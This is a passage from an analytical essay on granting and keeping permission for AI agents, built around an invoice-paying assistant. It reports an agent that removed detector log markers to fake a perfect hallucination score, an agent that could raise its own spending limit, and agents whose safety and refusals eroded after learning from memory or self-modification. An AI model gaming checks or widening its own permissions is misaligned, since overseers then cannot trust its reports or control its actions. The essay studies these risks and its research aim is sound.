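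Amazon asked the court to reconsider. According to MLex (2026), it argued that site owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents and should set the terms on which agents enter. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint that Amazon filed on 21 September, a day after it began to block Meta's new assistant, Muse. Muse's users saw a message saying that unauthorised AI agents violate the conditions of use that Amazon's customers have agreed to.

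Amazon's position here is stronger than it may seem. If the customer is the one who enters, her permission is limited by what she agreed to when she opened the account, and she can't give an assistant a right that she gave up. The courts must decide whether the conditions have that effect. Blocking doesn't depend on winning the argument, because it stops the assistant from shopping whether or not it has permission.

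In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, the trial judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

### Passing permission to other agents

An assistant may hand part of its work to other agents, for example by asking one to check an invoice and another to pay it. It can pass on no more permission than it has. If the manager lets it pay approved suppliers up to $500 until Friday, and it tells a payment agent to pay any supplier up to $1,000 this month, the payment agent may still pay only approved suppliers, up to $500, until Friday. With S₁ for the scope that the manager gave, S₂ for the scope that the assistant passed on, and so on down the chain, the last agent's permission covers only what appears in every scope:

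S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

This assumes that the assistant is allowed to delegate. Permission to pay a bill doesn't automatically include permission to let somebody else pay it, since the manager may have chosen this assistant because she had tested it.

The formula also fails to protect a shared budget. Suppose the assistant may spend $1,000 a week and gives each of three payment agents permission to spend $500. Each grant is within the assistant's scope, but together they allow $1,500, so somebody has to keep a running total for the whole chain.

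People with authority can sometimes permit actions they are not allowed to take themselves. In many companies, the person who approves a payment is not allowed to make it, so the manager can permit the assistant to pay an invoice that she cannot pay herself. She can permit only payments she has the authority to approve. The assistant has no authority to approve payments, only permission to make this one, so it can pass on at most that permission.

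Approvals can also become distorted as agents pass them along. If the checking agent tells the payment agent that the manager has approved a $2,000 invoice, the payment agent has only a report of an approval. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to treat approvals relayed by an agent without the authority to give them as reports, and adds that authority to approve can't grow as it passes down a chain.

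*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for outsiders to check such chains. It builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one service with an account from another or give an app limited access to their data. An agent would carry credentials that identify it and its user, and another that records what the user has delegated to it. A bank could then check who the assistant was acting for and whether the delegation covered the payment. The paper also proposes translating permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that a computer can enforce and an auditor can inspect.

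Such a credential would expose the false claim in the cleaning invoice, since the supplier couldn't produce one from the manager. It wouldn't show that the manager was allowed to approve $2,000 unless the company had also recorded the limits of her authority. It also wouldn't settle a dispute like Amazon's, where everyone agrees that the user consented.

### Whether an agent can permit itself

An agent with broad discretion can seem to give itself permission when that permission actually came from people. In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent control the Deep Space 1 spacecraft. It was given only high-level goals and worked out the commands itself. When an electronics unit appeared to fail, it restarted the unit without asking anyone on the ground. The newsletter writer robotwave points out in *Much Ado About Autonomy* that the mission's engineers had still set the objectives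 and boundaries. NASA had already permitted Remote Agent to make decisions like restarting the unit.

Robotwave adds that today's agents inherit their credentials and permission from the people who deploy them. But an agent's credentials can allow actions it doesn't have permission to take. If the assistant's login also lets it edit its own payment limit, it can raise the limit from $500 to $5,000 and pay the $2,000 invoice, but it still doesn't have permission to do so.

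An assistant could reach that step by ordinary planning. Sileno and colleagues give a rule for how an institution should create powers, modelled on the reasoning of goal-driven agents. In simplified form:

want C, C is not the case, no available action brings about C, and B would make such an action available → want B

For example, C could be that the cleaners have been paid, and B could be raising the limit. An assistant that reasoned this way would want to raise its own limit, even if it had no wish to be free of the manager. Sileno and colleagues treat the conclusion as a provisional reason that other reasons can outweigh. So the assistant needs a reason not to change its limit, and the goal of paying invoices doesn't provide one.

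In some cases an agent does change its own permissions. The manager could tell the assistant that it may raise its limit to $1,000 in busy months. By raising the limit, the assistant permits itself payments that it was not allowed to make the day before. But it has this authority only because she gave it, and if she had set no maximum, the limit would restrict nothing. Rules that an agent imposes on itself have the same problem. The assistant might resolve never to pay more than $300 without a second check, and later drop the resolution. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that someone who is bound only to himself is not bound, because he can release himself whenever he likes. A self-imposed rule can still be useful, as a personal budget is, but nobody else can rely on it as a limit.

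Good intentions don't give an agent authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. The models should follow the chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result. Otherwise a model could treat its own estimate of the benefits as permission for almost anything.

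Even self-governing people, like the accountant who needs approval for a large payment, can decide without asking mainly about their own bodies, time and property. Anyone who thinks autonomy means self-government therefore has to say what, if anything, an artificial agent has authority over, because an agent that needs permission from others for everything it does hardly seems to govern itself. The invoice assistant doesn't own the account, the computer it runs on or the money it handles. If it has a claim over anything, it is probably over its own values.

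## Learning by acting when mistakes cannot be undone

The finance manager has the authority to let the assistant pay $2,000 invoices, but she would be unwise to do so before it can pay them well. If it can learn to pay them well only by paying them, however, it will never become competent while she waits.

Companies routinely break this circle with human trainees because they can correct most of a trainee's mistakes. A clerk who pays a bill late might cost the company a $40 fee and learn from the mistake. The circle is harder to break if one mistake can end the attempt, because no later success can make up for it. For example, the assistant might send the company's entire reserve to a forger, forcing the company to close.

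### Why learning theory usually assumes recovery

Researchers often judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which is how much less reward it collects than some better policy would have. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The usual guarantee is that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. An algorithm can achieve this by trying everything and then sticking to what worked, as long as later good choices can make up for any early mistake.

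That condition takes several forms. In the simplest problems, where an agent chooses repeatedly among a few options, researchers assume that rewards are bounded. Liaw and Plaut (2025) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that this limits the loss from any one bad choice. When actions also change the agent's situation, researchers assume either that somebody regularly resets the agent or that it can get from any situation to any other, which is called ergodicity. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) remark in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an ergodic environment contains no real danger, since an agent can recover from every mistake.

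A less obvious form compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its current position. An assistant that had bankrupted the company would score perfectly from that day on, because no policy could do better from there.

Without some extra assumption, no algorithm can guarantee success when mistakes cannot be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to permanently high reward and another to permanently low reward, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It can't safely try or ignore either one, so it has to guess.

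### How small risks accumulate

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each untested choice has an independent 5% chance of irreversible failure. An agent survives k such choices with probability 0.95ᵏ:

- 14 choices: 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49
- 45 choices: 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.10

An average over many agents can hide this. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, a 2026 tutorial, explains that when rewards multiply, the average across many runs can differ from what a single run experiences over time. Suppose each choice has a 95% chance of raising a company's assets by 10% and a 5% chance of wiping them out. Expected assets then grow by 4.5% per choice, since 0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045. After 45 choices, the average company has about 7 times its original assets, but about 90% of companies have nothing and the rest have about 73 times their original assets. An agent that maximised expected assets would keep making these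 choices.

The calculation assumes that the risk of each choice stays at 5%. If the agent learned enough from each choice to halve the risk of the next, its total chance of failure would never exceed 10%, however long it went on. An agent's long-run safety therefore depends on whether it can learn fast enough to keep the sum of its remaining risks small.

### An agent that never stops trying things

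Cohen and colleagues prove that asymptotic optimality, a well-known standard for learning agents, rules this out in dangerous environments. An agent meets the strong version of the standard if, in every computable environment (roughly, every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate), it eventually does about as well as any agent could from its current position. It may take any amount of time to reach that point and do badly in the meantime.

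The theorem also assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward for ever. Under these assumptions, for any event, with probability 1 either the event eventually happens or the agent permanently loses any recognisable opportunity to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They note that even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction, so a real-world agent with no such means must have lost many other abilities too.

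The main step of the proof shows that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose the assistant has paid unverified invoices 20 times, with poor results, and stops for good. Its experience fits the true environment, but it fits just as well with an environment in which a 21st attempt would have brought maximal reward forever. That environment is also computable, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in it, which requires a 21st attempt. The same argument applies to the 22nd attempt and every one after it.

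Now suppose that opportunities for some plan keep coming up, and that each time the agent follows the plan it has a probability of at least ε of being destroyed. After N attempts,

P(survival) ≤ (1 − ε)ᴺ

and this goes to zero as N grows. It is the same arithmetic as before, with no limit on the number of choices. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that need only be near-optimal on average.

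The result depends heavily on the standard covering "every computable environment", including those where the next forged invoice brings endless reward. Nobody would want an invoice assistant to take that possibility seriously. The theorem is therefore a better argument for giving up the standard than for expecting learning agents to destroy themselves, and Cohen and colleagues draw a similar lesson.

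An agent that weighs the likely gains from exploring against the losses can reasonably stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another action gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a 50% probability to the date never coming. At the first step, trying the uncertain action once has an expected value of 0.5875, which is higher than the safe reward. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the expected value of another attempt is at most about 0.46. The agent therefore stops exploring, so if the uncertain action starts giving a reward of 1 at step 150, the agent will never find out.

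### Exploring through a mentor

Stopping early doesn't make the first attempts safer. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, such as a person. At each step, Mentee estimates how much its beliefs would change if it watched the mentor act for a while. The larger this expected change, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action it currently believes is best.

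Mentee's probability of handing over to the mentor provably goes to zero, and its performance provably becomes at least as good as the mentor's. The first result holds because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. If it kept expecting to learn a substantial amount, it would eventually have learned more than there was to know. Once it expects to learn little more, it can accurately predict what the mentor's policy and its own would earn, so it would notice if its own were worse.

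Cohen and colleagues tested a simplified version of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with hidden traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than the mentor, while handing control to the mentor on only about 6.7% of steps. The test made the generous assumption that the mentor knew every trap, but the mentor did not know where the rewards were.

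A mentor could instead watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if she can recognise the danger in time, since it interrupts the agent less. But people sometimes avoid a dangerous action only because it is complicated or unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if someone else proposed it. For example, the manager may always phone a supplier out of habit before she changes its bank details, but still approve a neatly presented request from the assistant to change them without a call. In that case, asking her what she would do protects the company better than asking her to approve the assistant's request.

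Mentee is safe only when it explores. When it acts on its own beliefs, it may generalise badly and enter a trap. Its guarantee would still hold, because the guarantee compares Mentee with the mentor starting from the same position, and the mentor would also do badly from inside the trap.

### Counting the chance of catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use a stricter measure. At each step t the agent sees an input xₜ, such as an invoice, and either chooses an action yₜ or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. If mₜ is the mentor's action, regret after T steps is

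R = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, mₜ) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

So if the manager's decisions would avoid catastrophe with probability 0.99 and the assistant's with probability 0.97, the assistant's regret is 0.02. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people learn whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

Plaut and colleagues want this total to go to zero as the time horizon grows, because a shrinking average isn't enough. Suppose the average risk per step is 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. With 10,000 steps, the risk is 1% per step, but the chance of surviving them all is practically zero.

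The agent must also be able to apply an answer about one input to similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization. If copying the mentor's answer for input x′ replaces her answer for x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant L times the distance between the two:

|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

For instance, if L is 0.1 and two cleaning bills are 0.02 apart, treating the second like the first costs at most 0.002.

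Even with this assumption, the agent may fail if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent whose questions become ever rarer has a regret approaching 1, meaning it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. Their proof divides the possible inputs into more small sections than the agent has questions, and sets the right action in each section independently. An answer about one section doesn't help with the others, so the agent often has to guess. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the risks add up because the agent keeps guessing wrong.

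The agent can do better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. It then gives more weight to the candidate policies that have best predicted the mentor's answers, and normally follows one of them. Before it acts, it looks for a similar case in which the mentor chose the same action, and asks her if it finds none. The weighting keeps mistakes rare, and the check for a similar case limits the harm from each one. With both, regret goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks.

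### Rewards as well as survival

An agent that only avoids catastrophe could be useless, so the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues adds ordinary rewards and lets each action affect the situations that follow. Nobody resets the agent, and it cannot leave some situations once it enters them. Regret now compares two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the mentor and one by the agent. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, every later step adds to the agent's regret.

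Part of the agent's shortfall comes from getting into worse situations than the mentor would, and part from acting worse than she would in the situations it gets into. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that reliably avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense keeps both parts small. If n numbers describe each situation, regret and questions both grow no faster than roughly

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The exponent is always below 1, so both grow more slowly than time. An agent can therefore, in principle, earn nearly as much as its mentor while asking her less and less often, even when some mistakes are permanent.

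How much less often depends on the rate of growth. If questions grew as the square root of the number of steps, 10,000 steps would need 100 questions and a million would need 1,000. The proven rate is much slower to pay off. Ignoring the constants in the formula, the figures are:

| Growth in questions | In 10,000 steps | In 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 100 (1%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |
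| Proven bound, n = 1 | 1,000 (10%) | about 31,600 (3.2%) |
| Proven bound, n = 10 | about 6,600 (66%) | about 534,000 (53%) |

If each situation is described by ten numbers, the manager would still be answering questions about half the assistant's decisions after a million of them. Plaut and colleagues call the growth "only barely sublinear" when n is large. The agent needs answers from across the range of possible situations, which expands very quickly with n. If ten examples cover one feature of an invoice, covering every combination of six features takes a million. However, these are worst-case limits for an agent that begins with no knowledge, and Plaut and colleagues expect that earlier data could improve them a great deal.

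### Mentors who err and dangers that look familiar

All of these guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the manager makes an irreversible mistake in one decision out of 1,000, her chance of making none in 10,000 decisions is about 0.00005. An assistant could match her almost perfectly and still be nearly certain to ruin the company. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build an application that has no mentor who is almost always safe.

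An agent might do better by learning to correct its mentor. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), a learner can pay for an expert's answer without having to follow it. It learns how to adjust each expert's answers while also learning which are worth the price. The proven limit on its regret includes the errors it makes before the adjustments are accurate. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) allows for suboptimal demonstrators and proves that the learner's shortfall then grows at most as the square root of the number of rounds. But that result assumes bounded rewards, and a limit on accumulated error does not by itself rule out a fatal early error.

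The other weak point is the measure of similarity. Suppose a forger copies the cleaning firm's monthly invoice and changes only the bank account number. By most measures it is almost identical to a dozen invoices the manager has approved, so the assistant would pay it without asking. Local generalization fails here unless the measure weights the account number heavily. Plaut and colleagues discuss a medical example in which a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray look alike, but the risk of cancer might jump at 3 mm. They reply, correctly, that a good description would place the two spots far apart. But someone has to know that the threshold matters before the agent can learn safely, so part of the agent's safety comes from its designer's knowledge.

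Experiments suggest that knowing when to ask for help is hard even in simple settings. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) trained "novice" agents on tasks such as grid mazes and video games, then gave them unfamiliar versions of the tasks. An expert could take over, but the novice incurred a penalty when it did. Each novice had to decide when to hand over control and when to take it back, without having worked with the expert before. The researchers compared 23 methods in 19 environments and evaluated more than 2,600 policies. No method was consistently the best, and the best policies they found still performed substantially worse than the best possible ones.

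The comparison was a little unfair because the researchers estimated the best possible performance by training a policy on the test tasks with the expert present. They also attribute the gap to the simple kind of policy that the methods used, so better designs might narrow it. Still, these environments are much simpler than a company's mailbox.

Deployed models don't meet the other assumptions exactly either. The theory in the 2025 paper requires an agent that can see everything relevant about its situation, but the assistant can't see that the manager is about to dismiss the cleaners. The theory also requires a known class of policies that includes the mentor's, and nobody can write down such a class for a finance manager. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Their proof shows that the circle can be broken under stated conditions, but the manager can't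 use it to work out how many invoices she must check before stopping.

### Learning without a mentor

A mentor may also be unavailable, or too expensive when a company runs thousands of agents. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain. At each step, it either follows a policy that works in familiar situations or does nothing. If it does nothing, it receives a reward of zero and learns nothing. If it follows the policy, it can gain at most 1 but could lose any amount.

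An agent that always acts on the first round, however strange the situation, can provably have infinite expected regret if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, caution doesn't help, because the agent has no safe way to find out where its policy works. Between these extremes, an agent can act only in situations close to familiar ones and stop wherever the results show harm. Its average regret then goes to zero, as long as the situations keep coming from the same distribution. This approach becomes impractical when it takes many numbers to describe each situation.

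When mistakes cannot be undone, it matters whether the agent has any action that is both safe and informative. In *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, Saligrama (2026) defines a commitment as an action that leaves the agent no safe way to continue if its favoured view of the world is wrong. The agent therefore needs the evidence that justifies a commitment before it acts.

In his example, a controller runs a device that may be healthy or worn. Stronger commands earn more reward and reveal more about the device's condition, but if it is worn they also use up a limited heat allowance. Until the controller has ruled out wear, it must keep the sum of its squared commands within the worn device's allowance. This also limits how much it can learn. In the usual unit of information, the nat, it can collect at most

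θd₀ / (2σ²)

where θ is how fast a worn device heats up, d₀ is the heat allowance and σ measures the noise in the sensor. This limit stays the same however long the controller waits. But if the controller may cause a failure with probability at most 1/T² over T rounds, the evidence it needs is about 2 log T, which keeps growing.

For example, let θ = 1, d₀ = 2, σ = 1 and the largest command be 1. The controller can collect at most 1 nat of information but needs about 18 for 10,000 rounds. If it never takes the risk, it earns at most about 141, while a controller that knew the device was healthy would earn 10,000. By Saligrama's simplest bound, any safe controller loses on average at least 18% of the difference between these two earnings when the device is healthy.

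Saligrama also proves that an agent can recover nearly all of the lost reward when it has a safe experiment it can repeat and keep learning from. If a vehicle's braking ability is unknown, braking as hard as possible is both the safest action and the most informative one. Similarly, the invoice assistant could send one cent to a new account and ask the supplier, through contact details already on file, to confirm that it arrived. This would catch a wrong account number before the assistant sent $2,000, though it wouldn't show whether the bill was fair.

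### Simulation and demonstrations

An agent can also learn before it acts, by practising in a simulation or by studying what experts did. In a simulation, it can bankrupt companies repeatedly without doing real harm, but it learns only about the dangers that the simulation includes. If the simulation has no forged invoices, for example, the assistant may be confident but unprepared for them. Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet situations that their training didn't cover.

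Experiments by Danesh and colleagues give some evidence on this. To choose which policies to test, they simulated an agent facing tasks beyond its ability, using the fully trained novice as the expert and a deliberately under-trained copy as the novice. They found this effective for choosing among policies. However, to build the simulation they needed to know roughly how badly the real novice would do on the unfamiliar tasks, and they excluded several environments where they couldn't match those conditions closely enough. A company that hasn't yet let its assistant pay large invoices doesn't know how badly the assistant would do.

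Demonstrations come from the real environment, so they include details that a simulation leaves out. However, they contain few examples of recovering from trouble, because a good expert rarely gets into it. The clerk's records show how to pay a valid invoice, but they may not show how to recover a payment sent to the wrong supplier. The records also omit her reasons, which is why Ortega and colleagues argued that recorded demonstrations are often not enough.

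Combining demonstrations with practice can work better than demonstrations alone, as it did for Zhang and colleagues on their simulated shopping site. But their models practised and were tested on the same site. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Danesh and colleagues measured how well the skills carried over to real accounts with real money.

Practice and demonstrations may therefore be more useful for giving an agent a safe starting point than for replacing real experience. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) analyses an agent that begins with a safe policy and learns from there. The analysis splits the agent's regret into a part related to the safe policy and a part that comes from learning. For an invoice assistant, the starting policy might come from the clerk's records, but the company would still have to check that it was safe.

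The manager can also change the environment so that the assistant's mistakes are recoverable. Cohen and colleagues compare this to bringing up a child, whose parents try to arrange things so that she might break an arm but not her neck. Similarly, a $500 limit would keep the assistant's mistakes small, and a queue that holds payments overnight would leave time to reverse them. The assistant could then learn from real invoices, including its own mistakes. What it learned might not apply to a $200,000 invoice, though, because forgers may work much harder to fake large ones.

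## Whether permission still holds after the agent has changed

Suppose the finance manager tries the assistant on 300 invoices of up to $2,000, some of them forged, and it handles every one correctly. If its true error rate were 1% or more, the chance of this would be less than 5%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. She raises its limit to $2,000. Over the next six months, the assistant takes notes on suppliers, writes itself a few small programs and receives two updates from the firm that sells it. Her permission still stands, because she gave it to "the assistant" until further notice and hasn't withdrawn it, but her evidence comes from testing the assistant before these changes.

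The value of that evidence now depends on what has changed. If the assistant has only noted one supplier's address, the 300 results are probably as informative as before, but a new language model could make them nearly worthless. Retesting fully after every change takes a lot of work, and a small retest proves little. If an update has raised the error rate to 5% and the manager tries only 20 invoices, the assistant still has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of getting them all right and passing.

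People also learn and forget, but few companies regularly re-examine their employees. People mostly change slowly and in ways their colleagues recognise, whereas software can change overnight, in every copy at once. A new version also keeps the old one's login and all its access, even if nobody has decided that it should.

### Four kinds of change

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe a learning agent by its language model, its memory, its tools and its workflow, which is the sequence of steps it follows. If θ stands for all of these together, τ for what the agent did on a task and r for the feedback it received, then learning is a rule f that produces the next version:

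θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

Designers usually choose f to raise the agent's performance. Unless their measure of performance includes respect for limits, a change that weakens that respect can still count as an improvement.

Someone deciding whether a permission should stand can reasonably treat tools and workflow together, since both are usually code that people can read. We also need to add the case in which an agent helps build its successor.

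| What changes | Example | Who can see the change | Whether anyone can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and memory | The assistant records that one supplier's bills are always right | The company can read the note, but may not foresee its effects | Yes, by deleting the note |
| Tools, skills and workflow | It writes a program that copies bank details from invoices | Anyone who can read the code, though faults are easy to miss | Yes, if somebody kept the earlier version |
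| Parameters | The vendor trains the language model on past payments | The vendor knows that the numbers changed, but has to test what that did | Yes, from a saved copy; further training may not undo the damage |
| Successor | The assistant writes part of the code and training data for the next version | The developer, if it recorded which parts agents produced | The company can go back only while the vendor still offers the old version |

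None of this reverses what the agent did in the meantime. If the assistant has paid a forged bill because of a bad note, deleting the note doesn't bring back the money. Changes to memory are also the most likely to go unreviewed, because they happen during ordinary work and no vendor announces them.

### Safety before and after learning

Shao and colleagues had a coding agent repair software faults for three rounds and write down the strategies it had learned. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code. When given its own notes, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Its parameters did not change. The comparison doesn't show whether the content of the notes or just the extra text caused the drop, but a company using the agent would get fewer refusals either way. When the researchers told the agent to treat its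 notes as reference material and decide for itself, refusals rose only to 66.9%.

Another of their experiments is closer to the invoice assistant. A simulated customer service agent served customers for 100 rounds and could look back at how they had rated its earlier actions. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test queries. It behaved steadily until round 60 and then suddenly became much less safe. According to its logs, it had recently received a high rating for refunding a customer who had no good claim, and had learned to associate refunds with high ratings. Ten queries are too few to measure the change precisely, but the case suggests that one entry in an agent's memory can make it unsafe even after a long good record.

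In a larger test, Shao and colleagues wrote the histories themselves, for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Given such a history, seven leading models failed 71.8% of the time on average, by choosing an action that had scored well in the past but harmed the user or the business. None of them did so without a history. One medical agent told a gunshot victim to take deep breaths. The researchers designed the histories to be misleading, so the result shows how easily memory can mislead a model, but is only weak evidence of how often ordinary experience would.

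Changes to parameters had a more gradual effect. Shao and colleagues trained a model for 200 steps with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns from its attempts to solve them. They tested the model every ten steps and found that its safety gradually declined, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In a separate test, an agent that operates a computer stopped avoiding phishing sites after it had trained on tasks built around its own failures. Extra safety training repaired little of the damage. It raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its starting rate.

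Reading an agent's new code gives only partial protection. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent could write a tool, for example to unpack an archive of files. In the second, it could reuse the tool in a riskier setting, such as on an archive that might have been designed to overwrite system files. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. In slightly under half of those cases, the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly, so someone who inspected only the tool would have approved it.

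The danger was even harder to spot in an optimised workflow, which an automatic search produced over 20 rounds. The workflow makes three independent attempts at a coding task and combines them. With it, refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to prefer the more detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the more dangerous one, and someone could read the whole workflow without noticing this.

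These experiments mostly measure whether an agent refuses to do harm, not whether it stays within its permission. An assistant that would help a user write malicious code might still respect its spending limit. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier. But developers train both kinds of restraint in similar ways, and nobody has tested whether an agent still respects a spending limit after learning, so it would be rash to assume that it does.

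### An agent that rewrites its own code

In 2007, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. This would largely solve the manager's problem if the proof also covered the limits she set. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice and replace them with tests.

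The system starts with one coding agent, which can run commands and edit files. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, while the underlying language model stays the same. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and keeps it if it can still edit code.

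After 80 iterations, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes, progress soon tapered off. Progress also suffered when each agent could build only on the latest version, because one bad change then held back every later version.

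The improvements weren't tied to one language model. When the researchers switched both agents to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 59.5%. A company can therefore get a very different agent from the same language model, and it couldn't tell this from the model's name on the contract.

These scores measure coding, so a higher score is no evidence that the agent has stayed equally safe, especially since making several attempts and selecting one resembles the workflow that reduced refusals in experiments by Shao and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-improvement could amplify misalignment if the tests leave out safety, although they found no harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents.

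The researchers also tried the method on hallucination, which here includes an agent claiming to have used a tool that it never ran. One agent achieved a perfect score by removing the log markers that the researchers' detector looked for, although they had told it not to change the markers. Its score was therefore not evidence that it hallucinated less. People could catch this because the archive records every version's code and ancestry, but a company that accepted updates based on scores alone would have installed this version.

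Zhang and colleagues did not let the agents change how the system chose parents or maintained the archive, and they ran the agents in an isolated environment with time limits. They also suggest giving a future system a part that it can't modify, which would evaluate the rest and halt it if necessary. For the invoice assistant, the equivalent is to keep the payment limit at the bank and the test invoices with somebody else.

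Later systems let agents change more of themselves. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a 2026 system called Hyperagents lets agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which revises its own tools while working on a task. There is therefore no natural pause for a person to review a change before the agent first uses it.

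### Approving changes in advance

Regulators of medical devices met this problem early, because a program that reads scans may need repeated adjustment after hospitals start to use it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without filing a new application (Ropes & Gray, 2024). The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a further version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

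According to Vecchione in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. For instance, a manufacturer might plan to retrain its program on scans from new machines and promise to release the result only if it does at least as well as before on a fixed set of test scans. In von Wright's terms, the plan is a strong permission for the changes it describes, and the manufacturer can't treat silence about other changes as approval.

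The EU's AI Act, whose definition of an AI system allows for adaptation after deployment, has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. Under Article 43(4), as reproduced on myctrl.tools, if the provider determined a change beforehand and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment, the change doesn't count as a substantial modification and needs no new assessment.

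The case for approving changes in advance is that otherwise a system can learn only as fast as a regulator can reassess it. Without advance approval, manufacturers might leave a known fault in place because correcting it would require a new application. A plan for future changes also makes the manufacturer decide how to test a change before it has a result it wants to release.

A plan can cover only what its author foresaw, however. Nobody would have listed "stops refusing harmful requests" among the expected effects of practising on coding problems. Small permitted changes can also add up. Suppose a plan accepts any update that makes the assistant miss at most one more forged invoice in 100 than the previous version did. After twenty such updates, the assistant could be missing 20 more in 100. The manager can prevent this by comparing each update with the version she originally approved,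 and by testing for things the update wasn't supposed to affect.

### Reassessing after a substantial modification

If a high-risk system is substantially modified in a way the plan doesn't cover, Article 43(4) requires a new assessment, even if the same organisation keeps using the system. Under Recital 128, a system should count as new if its intended purpose changes or if a change, such as a new software architecture, may affect its compliance with the Act. The EU thus combines the two approaches, but an invoice assistant would probably not be high-risk, so the company would have to adopt such a rule voluntarily.

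Reassessment deals better with surprises because nobody has to predict what a change will do. It also bases the permission on evidence about the agent as it is now. But somebody has to decide which changes are substantial enough to require reassessment, and the size of a change is a poor guide. The refund that misled the customer service agent was a small change that added only one record to the agent's memory.

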